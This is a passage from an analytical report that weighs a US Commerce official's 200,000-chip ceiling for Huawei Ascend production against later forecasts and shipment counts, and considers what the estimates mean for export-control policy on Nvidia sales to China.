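In September 2025 SemiAnalysis predicted that Huawei's output would fall in 2026. It expected China's leading memory maker, CXMT, to produce about two million HBM stacks, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Without more foreign HBM, it wrote, Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends. It dismissed slower kinds of memory as substitutes because they were unsuitable for leading language models.

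Huawei did so anyway, splitting the Ascend 950 into two versions with the same logic dies. The 950DT uses HBM, while the 950PR probably uses something closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory that CXMT already makes in large quantities. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth. Huawei designed it for processing prompts, which takes a lot of computation but needs less memory bandwidth than generating answers.

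Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, and half of them are 950PRs:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The two forecasts nearly agree on how many chips Chinese HBM alone could supply, at 240,000 and 250,000 to 300,000. SemiAnalysis was wrong mainly about what Huawei could use besides Chinese HBM. The agreement is again weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI took its figures for CXMT's HBM wafers from SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI also took the 750,000 from a press report of Huawei's plans. Its smuggling figures are guesses based on unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, and it calls them highly speculative.

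Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, according to IDC's latest count, reported by TechNode. That is about twice what SemiAnalysis thought Chinese memory could support in the whole year. Some of these were surely 910Cs with foreign HBM, which SemiAnalysis had excluded from its estimate. But if Huawei ships as many in the second half, its total for the year will exceed 1.1 million, and SemiAnalysis thought even one million was out of reach without new foreign supplies.

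To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 chips in the second half, 62% more than in the first. This is plausible, since its shipments rose by up to 70% between the two halves of 2025. Every chip in Epoch AI's estimate has two logic dies, so 1.5 million chips would need three million dies. Huawei would then have far outgrown the plan relayed by IEEE ComSoc, which allowed for at most 1.6 million dies in 2026. The lower DIGITIMES forecast implies a little over a million high-end Huawei chips, which would need about two million dies.

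Huawei says demand exceeds what it can make. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, describes "a candid admission that supply cannot keep up" at the company's September 2026 conference, where Huawei also brought forward the training version of its next chip by three quarters. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company lacked the capacity to meet demand even inside China and had no plans to expand abroad. Xu gave no production figure, and Huawei could sell out at almost any level of output because Chinese companies have so few alternatives.

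Xu also said that Ascend chips were already outselling Nvidia's in China, but conceded that data on Nvidia's share were hard to collect. IDC's count for the first half of the year doesn't support that claim, because Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators and Huawei shipped 572,000. In the first half of the previous year, Nvidia had shipped about four times as many as Huawei. Huawei may have moved ahead over the summer.

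## Whether the 200,000 figure can be reconciled with the later data

Kessler's statement, taken at face value, meant that Huawei could finish no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. The figure would be closer to the later data if he was counting only 910Cs, or only chips whose logic dies came from Chinese factories. He stated neither limit, so both readings are interpretations.

### All Ascends, or only 910Cs

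On the plain reading, Kessler's ceiling of 200,000 was too low by a factor of about four. Old stock can't explain the gap between his estimate of capacity and IDC's count of shipments. To ship 812,000 chips while making at most 200,000, Huawei would have needed at least 612,000 finished chips in storage on 1 January 2025. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped only 507,000 in all of 2024. Even the 450,000 or so implied by DIGITIMES's forecast is more than double the ceiling.

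Kessler's number looks more like an estimate for the previous year. The Financial Times had put 2024 output at 200,000. In a 2025 report to the US government, later reviewed by the online magazine The Wire China, Nvidia put Huawei's 2024 sales at 200,000 to 450,000. Kessler's maximum for 2025 was therefore at the bottom of Nvidia's range for 2024. Nvidia forecast 2025 sales of one million, which was about 23% more than IDC later counted but much closer than the Commerce Department's estimate. Nvidia had an obvious interest in making Huawei look strong, and it did no new modeling, relying on CSIS, SemiAnalysis and several banks.

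If Kessler meant only 910Cs, the error is smaller. Estimates for that model range from about 300,000, implied by the Bloomberg story that IEEE ComSoc relayed, to SemiAnalysis's 653,000. The 200,000 ceiling would then be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 3.3. It might even have seemed high in June, since the Financial Times had reported a plan for only 100,000 910Cs.

The figure exactly matches the 200,000 910Cs that Bloomberg's sources said Huawei was ready to sell to customers. But the two are comparable only if Kessler meant "910Cs for outside customers" when he said "Huawei Ascend chip production capacity". That reading adds two conditions he didn't state, and it isn't hard to find a matching number when the conditions can be chosen to fit.

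There was no good reason to leave out the 910B either. According to Axios' *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors* (2025), Bernstein found that the 910B had more than twice the total processing performance of Nvidia's H20. The US had restricted the H20 in April, so it would have been strange for BIS to decide two months later that a stronger Huawei chip was too weak to count.

### Only dies made in China

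The reading that the 200,000 figure covers only China-made chips is harder to dismiss. A stockpile of TSMC dies isn't production capacity in the ordinary sense, and an agency that restricts chipmaking tools has good reason to estimate what Chinese factories can make. *Back to the Future*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in July 2025, treats the TSMC dies as the main source of disagreement. It contrasts an internal US government assessment of 200,000 with outside projections of 700,000 or more that include the TSMC dies.

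A month later, in a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), Moolenaar told Lutnick that the Commerce Department projected Huawei could "indigenously manufacture" up to 200,000 Ascends in 2025. The wording is suggestive, but it is Moolenaar's. He attributed the projection to Lutnick's offhand answer in the Senate, and his July letter, which cited Kessler, had said only that Huawei "can make" about 200,000.

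Shipment totals can't rule out this reading, because the TSMC stockpile was large enough to supply nearly all the chips. SemiAnalysis says most of the 2024 chips were 910Bs, so the 910C's share that year was between zero and half. The table shows the dies needed at both extremes, with and without packaging losses.

| | No 910Cs in 2024 | Half of 2024 chips were 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| Dies in 2024 shipments | 507,000 | 761,000 |
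| Dies in 2025 shipments | 1,458,000 | 1,458,000 |
| Both years, no packaging losses | 1,965,000 | 2,219,000 |
| Both years, 25% of 910Cs lost | 2,400,000 | 2,823,000 |
| Both years, 25% of all chips lost | 2,620,000 | 2,958,000 |

Only the last total exceeds the 2.9 million dies in SemiAnalysis's estimate of the stockpile. The shortfall is 58,000 dies, enough for about 22,000 finished 910Cs. That total is probably too high, because the 25% loss that CSIS reported was for the 910C, which is harder to package than the one-die 910B. So Huawei could have shipped everything SemiAnalysis counted in both years with few or no dies from SMIC. That is compatible with a limit of 200,000 chips with Chinese dies, with no such chips at all, or with a much larger number if Huawei was storing dies for lack of memory.

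CSIS's lower stockpile figure of two million TSMC dies, which Wccftech also used, makes the 200,000 ceiling harder to reconcile with the later data. With that stockpile and a loss of a quarter of its packages, Huawei would have needed between 400,000 and 960,000 dies from SMIC over the two years. Making 200,000 910Cs at that loss rate takes about 533,000 dies. The ceiling could therefore still hold, but if Huawei needed 960,000 dies from SMIC, more than 400,000 of them would have had to come in 2024.

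Estimates of SMIC's output are a better test, but they disagree. SemiAnalysis forecast enough output in 2025 for almost 1.5 million chips, more than seven times Kessler's number. J.P. Morgan's much lower forecast would give 225,000 to 244,000 910Cs after packaging losses, only a little above Kessler's ceiling of 200,000. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire raised the possibility that SMIC had made few or none of the 910B and 910C dies. In that case 200,000 would have been too high, but Kessler's estimate would still hold because he said "at or below" that number.

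Kessler's own words are the main evidence against the China-made reading. He projected that "most or all" of the chips would go to companies within China, so he was describing the supply that customers would receive. A Chinese cloud company gets much the same 910C whichever foundry made its dies. "Made in China" also can't have meant the whole chip. SemiAnalysis wrote in September that CXMT had not yet shipped much HBM, so few Ascends would have had Chinese memory in 2025. Under the China-made reading, Kessler would have had to exclude chips with Taiwanese dies but count chips with Korean memory.

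An analyst studying SMIC might sensibly count only chips made in China. But as Zafar recounts, Huizenga had asked Kessler what the number covered, and Kessler should have mentioned then that it left out perhaps two million dies. His figure may be right, but only if he meant chips made in China. If he did, his answer gave the subcommittee a badly misleading idea of how many chips China would have.

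### The White House estimate of December 2025

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Reprieve for Nvidia’s H200 Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) reported that officials had concluded Huawei could produce "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. They had also found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascends, performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 of its much stronger Blackwell chips.

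Kessler's figure of 200,000 and the December figure of "a few million" cover different things. Kessler spoke on the record about the whole Ascend line in 2025, while the December figure came from one unnamed person and covered only 910Cs in 2026. Kessler had also warned that China was catching up quickly, so the two estimates could both have been right. But if "a few million" means at least two million, Huawei would have had to increase its capacity at least tenfold in a year. More likely, officials had also raised their estimate for 2025, though Bloomberg did not report this.

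The new estimate was probably too high. Two million 910Cs would need about 16 million HBM stacks, which by SemiAnalysis's count is more than China had ever obtained. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* says Huawei reportedly planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI now expects 430,000.

Even Nvidia had been more cautious. According to The Wire China, it estimated in a report to the government that SMIC would have made just over 700,000 910Cs by the end of 2026, with output reaching 50,000 a month. Nvidia did predict several million Huawei chips for 2027, but these were 910Bs, and somebody may have mixed up the two models. Officials may also have ignored the HBM shortage. SemiAnalysis had calculated that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough of this memory for all its dies. Both explanations are guesses. If the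 second is correct, the government overestimated Huawei's output after first underestimating it by leaving out a stockpile.

Moolenaar objected within days, in a letter of 12 December (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He pointed out that the CloudMatrix 384 beats Nvidia's system only by using more than five times as many chips, and argued that a country's total computing power matters more than the performance of one system. He wrote that it was unclear whether China could produce the 910C "at scale, or even at all" without TSMC, and asked Lutnick for a briefing on the evidence by 15 January 2026.

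Moolenaar's doubts about the 910C have held up fairly well. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the chip in 2026 only as long as its foreign memory lasts. But those doubts don't apply to Chinese AI chips in general, because China seems able to make the Ascend 950 at scale, although each one is weaker than a 910C.

### Kessler's testimony in July 2026

Kessler returned to Congress on 14 July 2026, more than three months after Reuters published IDC's count. In his prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), he did not mention Huawei and mostly argued for more enforcement money, asking for $301 million, up from $122 million. The political news service Legis1 reported that members questioned him about H200 sales, Blackwell chips reaching Chinese companies and a freeze on new export blacklistings. Its summary does not mention Ascend output, though he may have discussed it in an answer the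 summary left out.

Kessler confirmed that some H200s had gone to China but gave no number. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, quotes him as saying there had been "very few shipments". Legis1 put the value of the licenses already approved at roughly $10 billion.

A month before the hearing, Guam's House delegate, Moylan (2026), proposed in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* that the Commerce Secretary tell Congress each year how many AI chips Huawei and Cambricon had made and how many they were likely to make next. The report would also name the foundries they used and give yields and the share of each factory's capacity devoted to AI chips. Those details would have made it possible to test the China-made reading.

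David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that US rules might still let Chinese firms order advanced chips from TSMC and Samsung (Feith 2026, *AI and the American Dream*). If he is right, an estimate limited to Chinese factories could again miss a large part of the supply.

### Whether the error matters for policy

Correcting Kessler's figure makes a large difference to how Huawei compares with Nvidia in number of chips. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's 2025 sales at 4.5 million chips. Huawei's output would be about 4% of that at Kessler's ceiling and 18% on IDC's count.

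The difference is smaller in computing power because Huawei's chips are weaker. McGuire's scenario of 800,000 910Cs equaled 5.3% of the processing power of Nvidia's 2025 production, so 200,000 would have equaled about 1.3%. Both percentages are slightly too high because some of Huawei's chips were 910Bs.

For 2026, Epoch AI compares the companies in H100-equivalents, which measure a chip's rated computing power relative to Nvidia's 2022 H100. Feith cited a separate estimate by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, of 6.89 million B300-equivalents for the US and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. One B300, a recent Nvidia chip, is worth roughly 3.4 H100s, because by Epoch AI's specifications it has 6.75 times the computing power of an Ascend 950, which has about half that of an H100.

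| Estimate | Huawei | Comparison | Huawei's output as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025, Kessler's ceiling | 200,000 | Nvidia, 4.5 million | 4% |
| Chips in 2025, IDC | 812,000 | Nvidia, 4.5 million | 18% |
| H100-equivalents in 2026, Epoch AI | 880,000 | Nvidia, 23 million | 4% |
| H100-equivalents in 2026, Institute for Progress (converted) | 210,000–540,000 | US, 23 million | 1–2% |

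The two groups' American figures are almost the same, although one covers Nvidia and the other the whole country. Their Huawei figures differ by a factor of 1.6 to 4, but Huawei is far behind in both.

Correcting the figure leaves much of the case against chip sales intact. In a July 2025 letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP, Moolenaar compared Kessler's 200,000 with the 14 million AI chips that American companies expected to deploy that year. IDC's count raises the ratio from 1.4% to 5.8%. Supporters of sales prefer high estimates. Nvidia told the government that Huawei's production and sales "will soar" if the US kept Nvidia out of China. But people can accept a high estimate without supporting sales. SemiAnalysis thought 200,000 was much too low and still wanted tighter controls, especially on HBM. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, asked "why would they go to TSMC?"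 and told The Wire China that the TSMC stockpile showed the controls were working.

The importance of an accurate count depends on the policy. Rhodium Group distinguishes the Biden administration's "freeze-in-place" approach, which held China to a fixed level of chip, from a "sliding scale" that lets American companies sell better chips as Chinese ones improve. Only the sliding scale requires a precise estimate of Huawei's output, because somebody has to decide when Huawei is making enough good chips for the limit to rise.

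Moolenaar proposed a strict version of the sliding scale in his August letter. The US would sell only chips slightly better than the best China could make at a commercially relevant scale, and would hold China's total computing power to 10% of America's. If BIS had missed 600,000 Ascends, it might have decided that the 910C was not yet available at scale and set the quality limit too low. But it would also have undercounted the computing power China already had and allowed too many American chips under the cap.

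The error also understated Huawei's sales in China relative to Nvidia's. IDC counted about 2.2 million Nvidia chips shipped there in 2025. At Kessler's ceiling, Huawei would have sold one chip for every 11 of Nvidia's, but by IDC's count it sold more than one for every three. In July 2025, the administration defended H20 sales by arguing that export controls would let Huawei take over the Chinese market. Kessler's estimate from a month earlier had made that look unlikely, but the later data make the risk look more serious.

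However, American sales can only take customers from Huawei if Chinese companies are able and willing to buy. Days after the H200 announcement, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who had backed the policy, conceded in Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) that "they're rejecting our chips". Feith testified that no H200s had reached China by April 2026, and suggested that Beijing's resistance might explain this as much as American licensing rules did.
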